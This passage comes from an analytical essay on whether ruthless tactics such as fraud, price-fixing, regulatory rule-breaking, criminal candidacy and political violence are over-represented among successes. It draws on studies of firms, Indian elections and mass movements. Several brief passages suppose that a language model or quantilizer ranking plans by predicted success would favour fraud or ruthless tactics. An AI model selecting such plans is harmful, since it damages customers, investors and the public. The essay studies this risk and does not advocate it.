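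Selection can even create a correlation among winners that does not exist among all the candidates. Suppose half of a company's 1,000 employees are able, half are ruthless, and the two traits are unrelated. The company promotes everyone who has at least one of them. Of the 750 new managers, 500 are ruthless, and half of those are able. The other 250 are all able, since they could not have been promoted otherwise. A study of managers alone would find that the ruthless ones are less likely to be able.

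### Causing success and accompanying it

A tactic may be more common among successes because something else causes both the tactic and the success. Previous success could be one such cause. Paul Gompers and three colleagues followed several thousand venture-backed companies from 1986 to 2003, including those that failed. According to a summary in *strategy+business*, founders who had succeeded before succeeded again 30 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for first-time founders.

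Experienced founders may also have more power to bully suppliers. Suppose that half of all founders are experienced, and that 20 per cent of experienced founders bully suppliers but only 10 per cent of newcomers do. Even if bullying has no effect on success, about 26 per cent of the bullies will succeed, against 24 per cent of the rest, because a larger share of the bullies are experienced.

Writers on success often confuse whether a tactic causes success with whether it is more common among successes. People who want advice need to know whether the tactic causes success. Selecting successes favors any tactic that is more common among them, even if it didn't cause the success, as with the gifted fundraisers who invented benefactors.

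But the association has to hold among the plans that the system is ranking. Large companies might break more rules and earn more simply because they are large, and a study of companies would then link rule-breaking to profit. The plans for the new hospital all start from the same town with the same resources, so dishonest plans cannot rank higher because their planners had more resources, but they can rank higher because their planners were more skilled and wrote the rest of the plan better. Causal evidence is therefore useful even when the question is statistical, because an advantage that comes from the tactic itself is more likely to carry over to a new task than one that comes from the wealth of the people who used it.

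### What a language model learns from success stories

If a language model proposes the plans or predicts which will succeed, biases in written accounts can directly affect the selection. Rosenzweig's objection to *Good to Great* also applies here, because the model learns about success largely from what people wrote about winners and losers.

These biases could make the model overestimate or underestimate how well ruthless tactics work. Ruthless founders who failed before anyone wrote about them are missing from the text, which would make their methods look more effective than they are. But if writers described successful founders' bullying as resolve, the model may underrate bullying or propose it under a kinder name. Finding out which error is larger would require testing the model's predictions on plans whose results it has not seen, because counting biographies can't show this.

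A quantilizer ranks plans by predicted success, so an ineffective tactic will still become more common among the selected plans if the model predicts that it will work.

### Questions to ask of each study

Studies of firms, politicians and employees differ widely in how well they avoid these errors. For each one, it helps to ask:

1. Did the researchers count failures, and do they know how common the tactic was in the group they studied?
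2. Who recorded the tactic, and did they already know the outcome?
3. Were winners more or less likely than losers to get caught?
4. Does the measure of success partly count the tactic itself?
5. Could size, wealth or skill explain the result, and would that factor also vary among plans for a single task?
6. Had the people in the study already passed some earlier selection?
7. Does the result concern average performance or only the very top?

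## Firms and founders

Writers usually describe founders' misbehaviour after the founders have become famous, but the American National Longitudinal Survey of Youth recorded it beforehand. The survey has followed 12,686 people since 1979, when they were aged 15 to 22. In 1980 they answered questions about whether they had shoplifted, damaged property, fought at school, used force to get something, sold drugs or had trouble with the police. *Smart and Illicit* (Levine and Rubinstein, 2016) combined 20 of the answers into an index of illicit activity and compared it with the participants' work and earnings up to 2012.

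### Teenage rule-breakers

Most self-employed people are not founders in the usual sense. Many are carpenters or truck drivers who work alone, so the two economists separated owners of incorporated businesses from other self-employed people. A corporation protects its owner from personal liability, which matters most to someone who plans a large, risky venture. The median incorporated owner in the survey earned about 50 per cent more an hour than the median employee, while the median unincorporated owner earned about 15 per cent less.

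Incorporated owners had also broken more rules when young. The table gives the percentage who reported each experience. The last column compares the odds for incorporated owners, counted here as the winners, with those for all workers.

| Experience when young | All workers | Employees | Unincorporated owners | Incorporated owners | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took something by force | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2.1 |
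| Stole something worth $50 or less | 21 | 21 | 23 | 26 | 1.3 |
| Stopped by the police | 19 | 18 | 21 | 26 | 1.5 |

The ratio for force is the least precise, because rounding alone could put it between 1.7 and 2.6. Force was also more common among unincorporated owners, who mostly earned less than employees, so part of the link is with self-employment rather than success.

The link between illicit activity and incorporation depends heavily on ability. In one of Levine and Rubinstein's models, which adjusts for family income and parents' education, each extra standard deviation of illicit activity was associated with about 30 per cent higher odds of running an incorporated business, rather than holding a job, for people at the 90th percentile of an aptitude test. For people at the 10th percentile, illicit activity made almost no difference.

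Earnings follow the same pattern. Among white men who worked full time, those who scored above average on both aptitude and illicit activity gained about $7,000 a year at the median, or 12 per cent, when they moved from a job to an incorporated business. The rest gained $716, or 1 per cent. Very able men with little illicit activity gained nothing, so ability alone doesn't explain the difference. When men in the first group started unincorporated businesses instead, their earnings fell by about $1,900.

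This study avoids several of the usual errors. The misbehaviour came before the success, so the halo effect could not bias how it was measured, and the earnings gain remained when Levine and Rubinstein gave short-lived businesses as much weight as lasting ones. But the survey has no data on how these people ran their companies, and someone who shoplifted at 17 may keep scrupulous accounts at 40. The index also includes gambling and drug use, which are poor guides to how a person treats competitors. The businesses were also mostly small, and the median incorporated owner had two employees.

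Among able people, the likelihood ratio for a general willingness to break rules therefore looks modestly above 1 when success means a prosperous small business. The survey includes too few founders of giant companies to show whether the ratio is higher or lower for them.

### Large companies that break the law

Among large companies, much lawbreaking seems to follow success. *Why "good" firms do bad things* (Mishina, Dykes and colleagues, 2010) studied manufacturers in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and found that a company was more likely to act illegally when it had exceeded its own targets or outsiders' expectations. The effect of exceeding outsiders' expectations was stronger at prominent companies.

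strategy+business' *Doing Well by Doing Bad* describes a study of 194 companies between 1990 and 1999. The researchers searched newspapers, regulatory filings and a newsletter on corporate crime, and found 469 incidents, including environmental violations, false claims and anticompetitive conduct. Pacific Standard's *Moral Dilemma of ‘What Have You Done For Me Lately?’* reports that 382 of these involved prominent companies, which the researchers defined as those on *Fortune*'s list of most admired companies.

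The 382 incidents show little without the share of prominent companies in the sample. Prominent companies offended more than four times as often as the rest if they made up half the sample, but only about 10 per cent more often if they made up four-fifths. They also tend to be large, with more factories that might break an environmental rule, and newspapers write about them more. The finding about performance is harder to dismiss, though falsifying its accounts will make a company appear to perform well.

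Mishina and colleagues explain the pattern by fear of loss and by hubris. Managers who have beaten expectations fear falling back, and they may come to feel that the law doesn't apply to them. This is nearly the reverse of March's model, in which firms with poor prospects have the most reason to take risks. The success also came before the crime, which is a reason not to read the study as evidence that crime makes firms successful.

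The punishment for discovered fraud can be severe. *Cost to firms of cooking the books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 companies that American regulators pursued for false financial reports between 1978 and 2002. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the fraud was discovered. Fines and lawsuits accounted for 36 cents of the extra loss. Nearly all the rest was lost reputation, which means lower sales and worse terms from lenders and suppliers.

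By a rough calculation, this would lower the ranking of a fraudulent plan. Dyck and colleagues estimated that about a third of corporate frauds come to light. If a company keeps its extra dollar two times in three and loses $3.08 the third time, it loses 36 cents on average. Fraud would break even if the chance of discovery were about one in four. The calculation may overstate the loss, because it combines estimates from different sets of cases and regulators presumably pursue the worst frauds. It also leaves out any gains to executives, who may sell their own shares before the fraud is discovered.

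The penalty also varies. Carberry, Engelen and van Essen (2018), in *Which Firms Get Punished for Unethical Behavior?*, studied investors' reactions to 345 acts of corporate misconduct in five European countries. When the media blamed the company rather than individuals, investors reacted less harshly if they saw signs that the company could repair itself. A skilled planner might therefore expect a smaller loss than average.

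The likelihood ratio for accounting fraud is probably below 1 if success means a company's long-run value and above 1 if it means next year's share price. A quantilizer that ranks plans by next year's price would then favour fraud, even though fraud destroys value on average.

### Price-fixing

Economists have measured the gains from cartels, groups of competitors that agree to keep prices up, more thoroughly than the gains from almost any other illegal business tactic. John Connor's *Cartel overcharges* (2014) collects 2,041 estimates of how far cartels raised prices, from more than 700 studies and court decisions. The median overcharge was 23 per cent and the mean at least 49 per cent, so a minority of cartels raised prices far more than the typical one. Only 6 per cent of the cartel episodes showed no overcharge. *On the plausibility of small cartel overcharges*, by the consultancy Compass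 Lexecon, reports that a later edition puts the median at 25 per cent across 709 cartels.

These estimates come closer to a causal effect than most evidence about ruthless tactics, because economists try to compare the cartel's price with what the product would have cost without the cartel. But they cover only cartels that someone discovered or studied. In Connor's survey, convicted cartels were 19 per cent more effective at raising prices than unpunished ones, perhaps because large overcharges attract complaints. If so, undiscovered cartels may gain less than the average in these estimates.

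Many cartels also fail quickly. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed a range of studies and found that cartels last about five years on average, but many break up within a year and many others last much longer. Each member can gain by secretly undercutting the agreed price, and a cartel survives only if it can prevent this.

Threatening members who cheat does not seem to help a cartel last. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow report that international cartels that retaliated against suspected cheating were significantly more likely to collapse on their own, while those with a scheme to compensate members when demand shifted were less likely to break up. Retaliation may be a symptom of a cartel already in trouble, though, rather than the cause of its collapse.

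A cartel's profit after penalties depends on its chance of being caught. Suppose its members would sell $100 million of goods a year at competitive prices, but they raise prices by 23 per cent for five years and customers keep buying the same amount. The members take an extra $115 million. American sentencing guidelines start from a fine of 20 per cent of the affected sales, which is $123 million here, and customers can sue for three times the overcharge, or $345 million. If the cartel would have to pay both in full when caught, it breaks even on average when its chance of being caught is about one in four. If customers never sue, it profits on average unless that chance exceeds nine in ten.

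Nobody knows the real chance that a cartel will be caught, because nobody can count the cartels that stayed hidden. The likelihood ratio for price-fixing is therefore unknown when the task is to earn profits after fines and damages, though it is well above 1 when the task is to raise prices.

### Chief executives who want attention

Power-seeking is harder to find in company records than price-fixing. The closest trait that researchers have studied extensively is narcissism, an inflated sense of self-importance combined with a need for admiration. Narcissistic chief executives buy more companies, and bigger ones, which puts more people and assets under their control. Some of those purchases may benefit the business, so acquisitions are an imperfect sign of power-seeking.

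The finding about acquisitions comes from *It's all about me* (2007), in which Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. They judged narcissism from indirect signs, such as how prominent the chief executive's photograph was in the annual report. Companies with more narcissistic leaders had bigger wins and bigger losses, and their performance fluctuated more from year to year, but on average they did about as well as the others.

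If that holds generally, narcissists will be over-represented among both the best and the worst performers because their results vary more, not because they do better on average. But the sample comes from one sector during the dot-com boom and bust, when almost any bold strategy could have led to huge gains or losses.

Later studies have mostly measured average performance, and their results conflict. *The double‐edged sword of CEO narcissism*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 68 studies, found that narcissism can help a company's performance by encouraging innovation. Pavlína Honsová and two colleagues combined 124 studies from 2007 to 2025 and found that the result depended on how researchers had measured narcissism. Narcissism had a weak or negative link with performance when chief executives described themselves, and a small positive link when other people rated them. Indirect signs, such as the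 size of a signature, gave inconsistent results.

In *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company* (Prague University of Economics and Business), Honsová doubts that researchers can yet detect whether narcissism helps some companies and harms others. She argues that findings may conflict because the field has no measure of narcissism that is both reliable and easy to obtain. The 2007 study has this problem too, since a large photograph may reflect the publicity department's confidence rather than the boss's narcissism.

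Another meta-analysis suggests that narcissism widens the range of conduct as well as the range of results. In *CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility*, Ozgen, Sim and colleagues (2026) combined 420 studies and found that companies with narcissistic leaders did more of what researchers count as socially responsible and more of what they count as irresponsible.

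This evidence leaves the likelihood ratio for power-seeking tactics in business unknown. The average effect of narcissism is near zero or too poorly measured to detect, and the evidence of extreme results comes mainly from one industry. Still, there is some reason to expect the ratio to be higher among the most spectacular successes than among moderately good ones.

### Growing faster than the law can respond

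Some companies plan to break a rule and then get it changed. Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry, two American law professors, named the practice in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), which defines it as pursuing a line of business in which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. The company enters a market where its product is illegal or possibly illegal, and grows quickly until it is too big to ban. If officials then try to stop it, the company asks its customers to complain.

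Uber, the ride-hailing company, is the best-known example. In 2010, San Francisco's transport agency and California's utilities regulator ordered the company, then called UberCab, to stop operating without the proper licences. It dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. In 2013, California created a new legal category for ride-hailing companies. When New York's mayor proposed limiting the number of Uber's cars in 2015, the company added an app feature showing riders the long waits they could expect under his plan. The city dropped the proposal but imposed a limit three years later.

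Other methods went well beyond persuasion. In 2022 a former Uber lobbyist, Mark MacGann, gave *The Guardian* more than 124,000 internal documents from 2013 to 2017, known as the Uber Files. They describe a "kill switch" that staff used to cut off access to company data when authorities raided its offices. When executives worried that Uber drivers who joined a protest in Paris might be attacked, the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, replied that it was worth the risk and that violence would guarantee success. His spokesperson denied that he had ever sought to exploit violence at the drivers' expense. Uber said it would not make excuses for past behaviour that conflicted with its present values.

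Kalanick resigned in 2017 under pressure from investors after a run of scandals, and London refused to renew Uber's licence the same year. But Uber regained its London licence, and in 2019 it went public at a valuation of about 82 billion dollars.

One company's success is weak evidence of how likely its methods were to succeed, so Uber's rivals are a useful comparison. Sidecar and Lyft let drivers without taxi licences pick up passengers in San Francisco in 2012, before Uber did. Lyft became a much smaller public company, and Sidecar ended its ride service in 2015. Taxi Magic, an app that worked with licensed taxis, was available before Uber and never came near its size. If only unlicensed drivers could supply enough cars, then no lawful plan could have produced a company like Uber, and the likelihood ratio for ignoring the licensing rules was enormous in this market. Even then, Uber might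 not have needed the kill switch. The documents show what the executives did, but not whether Uber would have grown more slowly without the switch.

Popularity does not always protect a lawbreaker. The music-sharing service Napster attracted tens of millions of users in about two years, but American courts forced it to shut down its network in 2001. Its opponents were record companies with a strong copyright claim, and the judges did not depend on users' votes. Uber, by contrast, mostly faced mayors and local regulators, who answer directly or indirectly to the people who liked its rides.

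So regulatory entrepreneurship probably has a likelihood ratio above 1 for very large successes when the law forbids a product that customers want and politicians decide what happens next. The ratio across all markets is unknown because nobody has counted the companies that tried this tactic and failed.

### Theranos and the limits of boldness

Theranos, a blood-testing company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, also worked around the rules. It used a gap in American regulation that let a laboratory run tests of its own design without approval from the Food and Drug Administration. It campaigned for a 2015 Arizona law that let people order blood tests without a doctor. It used lawyers and private investigators against former employees it suspected of speaking to the press.

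Investors valued Theranos at about 9 billion dollars in 2014. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, claimed that it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2015 that the company did most of its tests on ordinary machines. The company closed in 2018. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022, and a judge sentenced her to more than eleven years in prison.

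Uber and Theranos were both secretive and willing to fight officials, but they broke rules for different purposes. Uber broke rules that kept a working service off the streets, and any passenger could see whether the car arrived. Theranos lied about whether its product worked, and a patient had no easy way to check a potassium reading. Such deception can raise money for years, but it cannot make the product work, and each new customer is another person who might notice.

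Whether a start-up counts as successful also depends on when it is measured. A researcher would have counted Theranos as a great success in 2014 but as a failure three years later.

Cases like this have encouraged the belief that fraud is common among "unicorns", private start-ups worth more than a billion dollars. The rate is hard to establish because American private companies don't have to publish audited accounts and have no traded share price whose fall would prompt lawsuits. Investors who discover a deception may also prefer to write off the money quietly. Ordinary start-ups receive even less scrutiny than unicorns, so a simple comparison of known cases would exaggerate the unicorns' share. The likelihood ratio for fraud as a route to a billion-dollar valuation is unknown, but lies could raise a valuation because it partly reflects what investors believe.

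### Whether mean people fail

Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, thinks aggression mostly hurts founders. In his essay *Mean People Fail* (2014), he observes that very few of the most successful people he knows are mean, even though the internet has shown that many people are. Comparing successful people with people in general is the right approach, provided that the people he knows are representative of successful people.

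Graham suggests several reasons. Fighting distracts founders from harder and more useful problems, and a start-up usually wins by getting ahead of its rivals rather than by attacking them. Talented people have other choices, so they won't stay with a founder who treats them badly. He also thinks the most successful founders tend to want to improve the world, which keeps them working when they could sell the company and retire.

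Graham's sample is much weaker than his reasoning. He knows many of these founders because Y Combinator chose to fund them, and he credits his wife and co-founder, Jessica Livingston, with an unusual ability to judge character. If she screened out mean applicants, his sample would leave out any who succeeded elsewhere. Founders also have good reason to be pleasant to a well-known investor, and their suppliers and junior staff might describe them differently.

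Graham does, however, value some rule-breaking. In *What We Look for in Founders* (2010) he listed "naughtiness" among the qualities Y Combinator wanted, and wrote that good founders delight in breaking rules, though not rules that matter. Sam Altman, then one of Y Combinator's most successful founders, had suggested a question on its application form that asked about a time when the applicant had beaten some system other than a computer. Levine and Rubinstein similarly mention Steve Wozniak, who hacked telephone systems before he co-founded Apple and believes that misbehaviour and creative thought are closely connected.

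The two essays are consistent if breaking rules is distinct from mistreating people, so that the likelihood ratio is above 1 for harmless mischief and below 1 for cruelty. The survey of young Americans fits the claim about mischief better than the claim about cruelty. Of the three experiences in the table, taking something by force had the highest ratio, and it is the only one that clearly involves a victim who was present. Taking a classmate's money as a teenager is different from bullying a supplier as a manager, but the result is the opposite of what one would expect if successful founders were naughty but never mean.

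The evidence on adult aggression in business is thin and mixed. Cartels that punished their members broke up sooner, while Uber put its drivers in danger and prospered. The likelihood ratio for aggressive tactics is unknown, and it probably varies with how easily the victims can leave. An engineer can resign from an unpleasant start-up within a month, but a small supplier cannot leave its only customer that quickly.

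Graham limits his claim in a similar way. He says the people he knows are founders, programmers and professors, and he is willing to believe that successful people in some other fields, such as drug lords, are mean. For most of history, he writes, success meant control of scarce resources, and people got it by fighting. Only one person can hold a throne, but a start-up can create something new and leave its rivals alone.

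## Elections, rulers and mass movements

Only one candidate can win a seat in parliament. Writers have argued for centuries that such contests favour the unscrupulous, but they disagree about why.

In *The Prince*, which he wrote around 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli argues that competition pushes rulers toward ruthlessness. A ruler who insists on acting well among many who do not will come to ruin, he says, and so must learn how not to be good and use that knowledge when necessary. Machiavelli is more selective about cruelty than his reputation suggests. He prefers cruelty that a ruler commits all at once and then ends over cruelty that grows with time.

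The historian Lord Acton wrote in an 1887 letter that power tends to corrupt and that great men are almost always bad men. Corruption is an effect of holding power, though people often cite his remark as a warning about who gains it. If office makes decent people worse, rulers will be worse than their subjects even where the contest for office did not favour bad candidates.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that totalitarian movements select for ruthless people in "Why the Worst Get on Top", a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). A leader who wants to impose a single plan on a country needs a large and united following, and Hayek thought that people unite most easily around hatred of an enemy or envy of the better off. He also argued that once the regime is in power, some of its posts require deceit and cruelty. Decent people refuse these posts, so those willing to do the work are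 promoted.

None of the three counted the schemers who failed. Cesare Borgia, Machiavelli's model of a new prince, lost his territories soon after his father, the pope, died.

### India's accused candidates

These arguments don't include counts, but counts are available for India. Since 2003, every candidate for the national parliament or a state assembly has had to declare any criminal cases against them. The Association for Democratic Reforms (ADR), an election watchdog, adds up the declarations.

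In India's 2024 election to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, 1,643 of the 8,337 candidates whom ADR analysed had declared criminal cases (Jeelani, 2024). Of the 543 winners, 251 had such cases (Governance Now, *Elections 2024*, 2024). Candidates with cases therefore won 15.3 per cent of the time, 3.5 times the 4.4 per cent rate for other candidates.

The odds formula can also be used to estimate the share of candidates with a case from the share of winners with one. Among the winners, 251 had a case and 292 did not, which gives odds of 0.86. Dividing by 3.5 gives odds of 0.245 for all candidates, which implies that about 20 per cent had a case. This matches the direct count.

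ADR's counts for earlier elections show that the ratio has grown:

| Election | Candidates with cases (%) | Winners with cases (%) | Accused who won (%) | Others who won (%) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 15 | 30 | 14.0 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 2014 | 17 | 34 | 13.2 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| 2019 | 19 | 43 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| 2024 | 20 | 46 | 15.3 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

These figures cover almost every candidate, including the losers, and the candidates made their declarations before the vote. Few studies of ruthlessness have data this complete, but a declared case is a poor measure of ruthlessness.

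Among the 2024 candidates, those facing serious charges, such as murder, kidnapping or rape, won less often than those facing only lesser charges, the opposite of what one would expect if ruthlessness won seats. The rates were 14 per cent of 1,191 candidates and 18 per cent of 452. The accused also made up a smaller share of landslide winners than of all winners. The Pioneer's *2024 winners' average vote share down by two per cent* reports that 106 winners with cases and 173 without took at least half the vote in their constituencies. The accused were therefore 38 per cent of this group, compared with 46 per cent of all winners.

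Most charges never lead to a conviction. Only 27 of the 251 accused winners in 2024 had declared a conviction. A charge goes on the record only after a court has taken up the case or framed charges, so it is more than gossip. But Prakash, Rockmore and Uppal note in *Do Criminally Accused Politicians Affect Economic Outcomes?* that political opponents have the incentive and the means to fabricate charges. Rivals have the most reason to do this to a candidate who might win, so good prospects may lead to a charge.

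In West Bengal's 2026 state election, 683 of 2,920 candidates faced criminal cases (DT Next, *West Bengal polls*, 2026), as did 190 of the 292 winners (The Hindu, 2026). Accused candidates were therefore about six times as likely to win as the others. Cases were pending against 74 per cent of winners from the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which had been in opposition in the state, compared with 43 per cent of winners from the Trinamool Congress, which had governed the state and so controlled its police since 2011. This difference may arise because governments bring charges against their opponents, though the BJP may also have picked rougher candidates.

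### Money and party tickets

Wealth predicts winning far better than criminal cases do. Goswami reports that 19.6 per cent of candidates with assets of at least 10 million rupees, then about 120,000 dollars, won in 2024, 28 times the rate of 0.7 per cent among poorer candidates. Wealth alone could account for the whole advantage of accused candidates if about 77 per cent of them, and 20 per cent of the others, had assets above that threshold. The published totals do not include these shares, but richer candidates were more likely to face charges in the 2004 and 2009 elections. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), about 6 per cent of the poorest fifth of candidates in those elections were under indictment, compared with nearly 20 per cent of the richest fifth.

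Party matters too. Nearly half of the 2024 candidates were independents, who hardly ever win, and only 14 per cent of them had cases. The comparison changes when it stays within one of the two largest national parties, the BJP and Congress:

| | Accused: won / stood | Others: won / stood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BJP | 94 / 191 | 146 / 249 | 0.84 |
| Congress | 49 / 143 | 50 / 184 | 1.26 |
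| Both parties together | 143 / 334 | 196 / 433 | 0.95 |
| Everyone else | 108 / 1,309 | 96 / 6,261 | 5.4 |

Among the nominees of these two parties, the accused won about as often as their colleagues. About 44 per cent of the nominees had cases against them, as did about 42 per cent of the winners, so whatever raised the share of accused politicians did so before polling day. The ratio in the last row is high for the same reason as the overall figure, because it combines strong regional parties with independents who had little chance of winning.

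Parties may have preferred to nominate accused candidates. But long-serving politicians have also had more time to be charged, and the data leave out people who sought a nomination and didn't get one.

Milan Vaishnav, a political scientist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest causal account of how criminals entered Indian politics in his book *When Crime Pays* (2017). In an essay drawn from the book, *India's Democratic Marketplace for Criminality*, he explains that strongmen first worked for politicians, intimidating opponents and sometimes stuffing ballot boxes. When the once-dominant Congress party weakened, they could no longer count on their patrons being re-elected and protecting them from the police, so they ran for office themselves. Parties welcomed them because elections had become expensive and these candidates funded their own campaigns.

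Vaishnav argues that many voters also choose such candidates knowingly. Where courts and police work badly and communities distrust one another, voters can take a criminal reputation as a sign that a politician will do whatever it takes to protect his own group. He may also settle disputes and hand out help that the state fails to provide. Such politicians do use coercion, but Vaishnav says that open intimidation at polling stations has fallen steeply since the mid-1990s, when the Election Commission began to enforce election rules more firmly.

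Other evidence suggests that many voters do not know about criminal charges against candidates, and dislike the charges when they learn of them. *Learning, Salience, and Voting* (George, Neggers and Gupta, 2026) reports an experiment during the 2017 election in Uttar Pradesh, India. Two days before the vote, phone companies sent messages to 1,400 of 3,800 villages, listing the charges against each major candidate. Accused candidates received 2.7 per cent fewer votes in those villages than in the others, and candidates without charges received 3.4 per cent more. The loss was largest for candidates charged with murder. Before a second experiment in 2022, only 34 per cent of voters could correctly say whether their legislator faced charges.

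Those effects are modest. The researchers estimate that informing every voter could have reversed between 8 and 23 per cent of the state's recent contests in which a candidate facing charges beat a runner-up who faced none. The accused winners of the other contests presumably had money, organisation or loyal supporters who did not mind the charges.

Dutta and Gupta (2014), in *How Do Indian Voters Respond to Candidates with Criminal Charges*, also use data from the 2009 election to conclude that voters punish candidates facing criminal charges. The typical candidate with two or more cases had about four times the assets of the rest, and they argue that this wealth made up for the stigma. The evidence that voters punish charges is less clear than their conclusion. The penalty comes from a model in which the effect of charges depends on wealth, and the headline figure is for a candidate with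 practically no assets. In their simplest model, which adjusts for party, constituency and relative wealth, accused candidates did slightly better than others.

Even parties may gain little from running candidates accused of crimes. In *Do Parties and Voters Disagree?*, Magesan, Szabó and Ujhelyi (2025) model how India's two main alliances choose candidates. They estimate that voters value accused candidates for their wealth, and that each alliance has more reason to run one when its opponent does. In many constituencies, both alliances would be better off if the law banned such candidates. This is close to Machiavelli's reasoning, in which a practice is worth adopting because rivals have already adopted it.

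The ratio of 3.5 would be right for a system that picked winners from a list of all 8,337 candidates, but not for one that ranked campaign plans for a single candidate, because threatening a rival would not make that candidate rich or win her a party's nomination. Among candidates who already had a major party's backing, the ratio was close to 1.

### Attacking an opponent

Campaign attacks are a milder form of aggression. Political consultants widely believe that they work, but the usual example, the American presidential election of 1988, does not clearly support this. George H. W. Bush came from ten points behind to win after a series of harsh advertisements. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*, by Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, cites later research which found that Bush had already taken the lead when his attacks began, and that his opponent attacked him just as often.

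In 2007, Lau and colleagues combined 294 findings from 111 studies. People remembered negative campaigns somewhat better than positive ones and learned slightly more from them, but the studies gave no reliable evidence that attacks win votes. The Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows*, a review that includes later work, also describes attacks as generally unhelpful to the attacker. Meanwhile, the parties attacked more. The Democratic committee for congressional elections increased its share of negative advertisements from 1 per cent in 2004 to 83 per cent in 2006, and the Republican committee increased its share from 46 to 89 per cent.

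One explanation for the poor results is that an attack also damages the attacker. In a two-way race that may not matter if the target loses more, but with three candidates the votes can go to someone else. Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, in *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, tested this in a real campaign for mayor in Italy and found that attacks strongly boosted the candidate who was neither attacker nor target. In their later survey about an invented race, voters who saw the attack thought the attacker less cooperative, more extreme and less likely to make a good mayor, according to *Election campaigns* (2021), a summary of the research.

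These are averages over many kinds of attack, and an accurate charge of embezzlement may work even when an insult would not. The likelihood ratio for a typical attack appears to be near 1, and is probably below 1 in a crowded race.

### The personalities of politicians

Researchers can rarely observe politicians' private tactics, so many study their personalities instead. Alessandro Nai, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, asks experts to rate candidates around the world on the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate). Candidates who score higher on these traits run harsher campaigns, but they do not consistently do better in elections. In his 2019 comparison of candidates from many countries, the traits did not all relate to electoral success in the same way. In experiments he ran with Jürgen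 Maier, Americans generally liked a fictional candidate less when the description included dark traits, although people with such traits themselves minded less.

Nai's experts know these politicians mostly from their public conduct, so they may infer a dark personality from a harsh campaign. They could also give a good rating to a candidate who had threatened people in private.

Two studies of American presidents are more favourable to at least some of these traits. Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues (2012) used experts' personality ratings of the 42 presidents up to George W. Bush to estimate two components of psychopathy. Fearless dominance, which means boldness, social confidence and calm under pressure, was associated with better ratings for leadership, persuasion and crisis management. Only the second component, impulsive antisociality, resembles ruthlessness. It covers recklessness and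 disregard for others, and it had no such benefits but was linked to impeachment resolutions in Congress and to tolerance of unethical conduct by subordinates.

Ashley Watts and colleagues (2013) applied the same method to narcissism. Presidents with more grandiose narcissism ranked higher for overall greatness and were more likely to have won the popular vote, but they also faced more impeachment resolutions and behaved unethically more often. The greatness rankings are doubtful evidence because they also rise with the number of Americans who died in war. The popular vote is a better measure, but the sample is only 42 men over two centuries, all of whom had already become president.

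Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues (2016) coded the gestures, expressions and speech of 151 US senators in recorded speeches for signs of virtues, such as wisdom and courage, and of the dark triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). To measure influence, they compared how many colleagues co-sponsored each senator's bills before and after the senator took a leadership post. Senators who showed signs of virtue gained influence from the post, while those who showed signs of vice, particularly psychopathy, gained none or even lost some.

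Comparing each senator with his or her own earlier record removes some differences in seniority and popularity. But a speech to a camera is weak evidence of someone's character, and co-sponsorship depends on willing cooperation, which a bully is likely to lose. A senator who gets his way by blocking other people's appointments would score poorly on this measure despite his influence.

### Mass movements with and without violence

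The best evidence that violence can hinder success comes from attempts to overthrow governments. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They deliberately chose campaigns with the hardest goals: removing a regime, expelling an occupier or breaking away from a state. Each campaign had at least a thousand participants, and it counted as a success only if it achieved its full goal within about a year of its peak and had discernibly contributed to that outcome.

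Violent campaigns succeeded 26 per cent of the time, about half the rate of nonviolent ones (53 per cent). But about two-thirds of all the campaigns were violent, so violent campaigns still made up about half of the successes. Someone who studied only the successful campaigns could easily conclude that violence works as well as nonviolence.

Chenoweth and Stephan explain the difference mainly by participation. The average nonviolent campaign drew more than 200,000 people and the average violent one about 50,000. Joining a guerrilla band takes fitness, training and a willingness to kill, whereas almost anyone can join a strike or a boycott. Soldiers and officials are also likely to have relatives and neighbours in a large and varied crowd, which makes them hesitate to attack it. When Ferdinand Marcos tried to steal the Philippine election of 1986, part of the army defected, and huge crowds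 surrounded the rebel soldiers to protect them. The troops Marcos sent refused to fire, and he fled within days.

Violence did better than nonviolence for at least one goal, secession. In these data, a few violent secession campaigns succeeded and all the nonviolent ones failed. Mass support may count for less in these campaigns because a state that loses a province rarely gets it back, while a governing party can survive losing an election.

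The most serious objection is that people consider their chances of success when choosing their methods. If a government is already weak, or lets crowds gather, organisers may prefer peaceful protest, and rebels may take up arms only after other methods have failed. Harder circumstances, rather than violence itself, would then explain why violent campaigns fail more often. Chenoweth and Stephan found that the nonviolent advantage remained when they adjusted for the regime's type and its use of repression, but such adjustments cannot capture everything the organisers knew.

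Small failures may also be missing from the data. A peaceful movement that police crushed at fifty members never reached the threshold of a thousand and left little trace. The same is true of small armed groups, and nobody knows whether peaceful or armed failures are missing more often. Chenoweth and Stephan asked regional specialists to look for omitted campaigns, which reduces the problem but cannot remove it.

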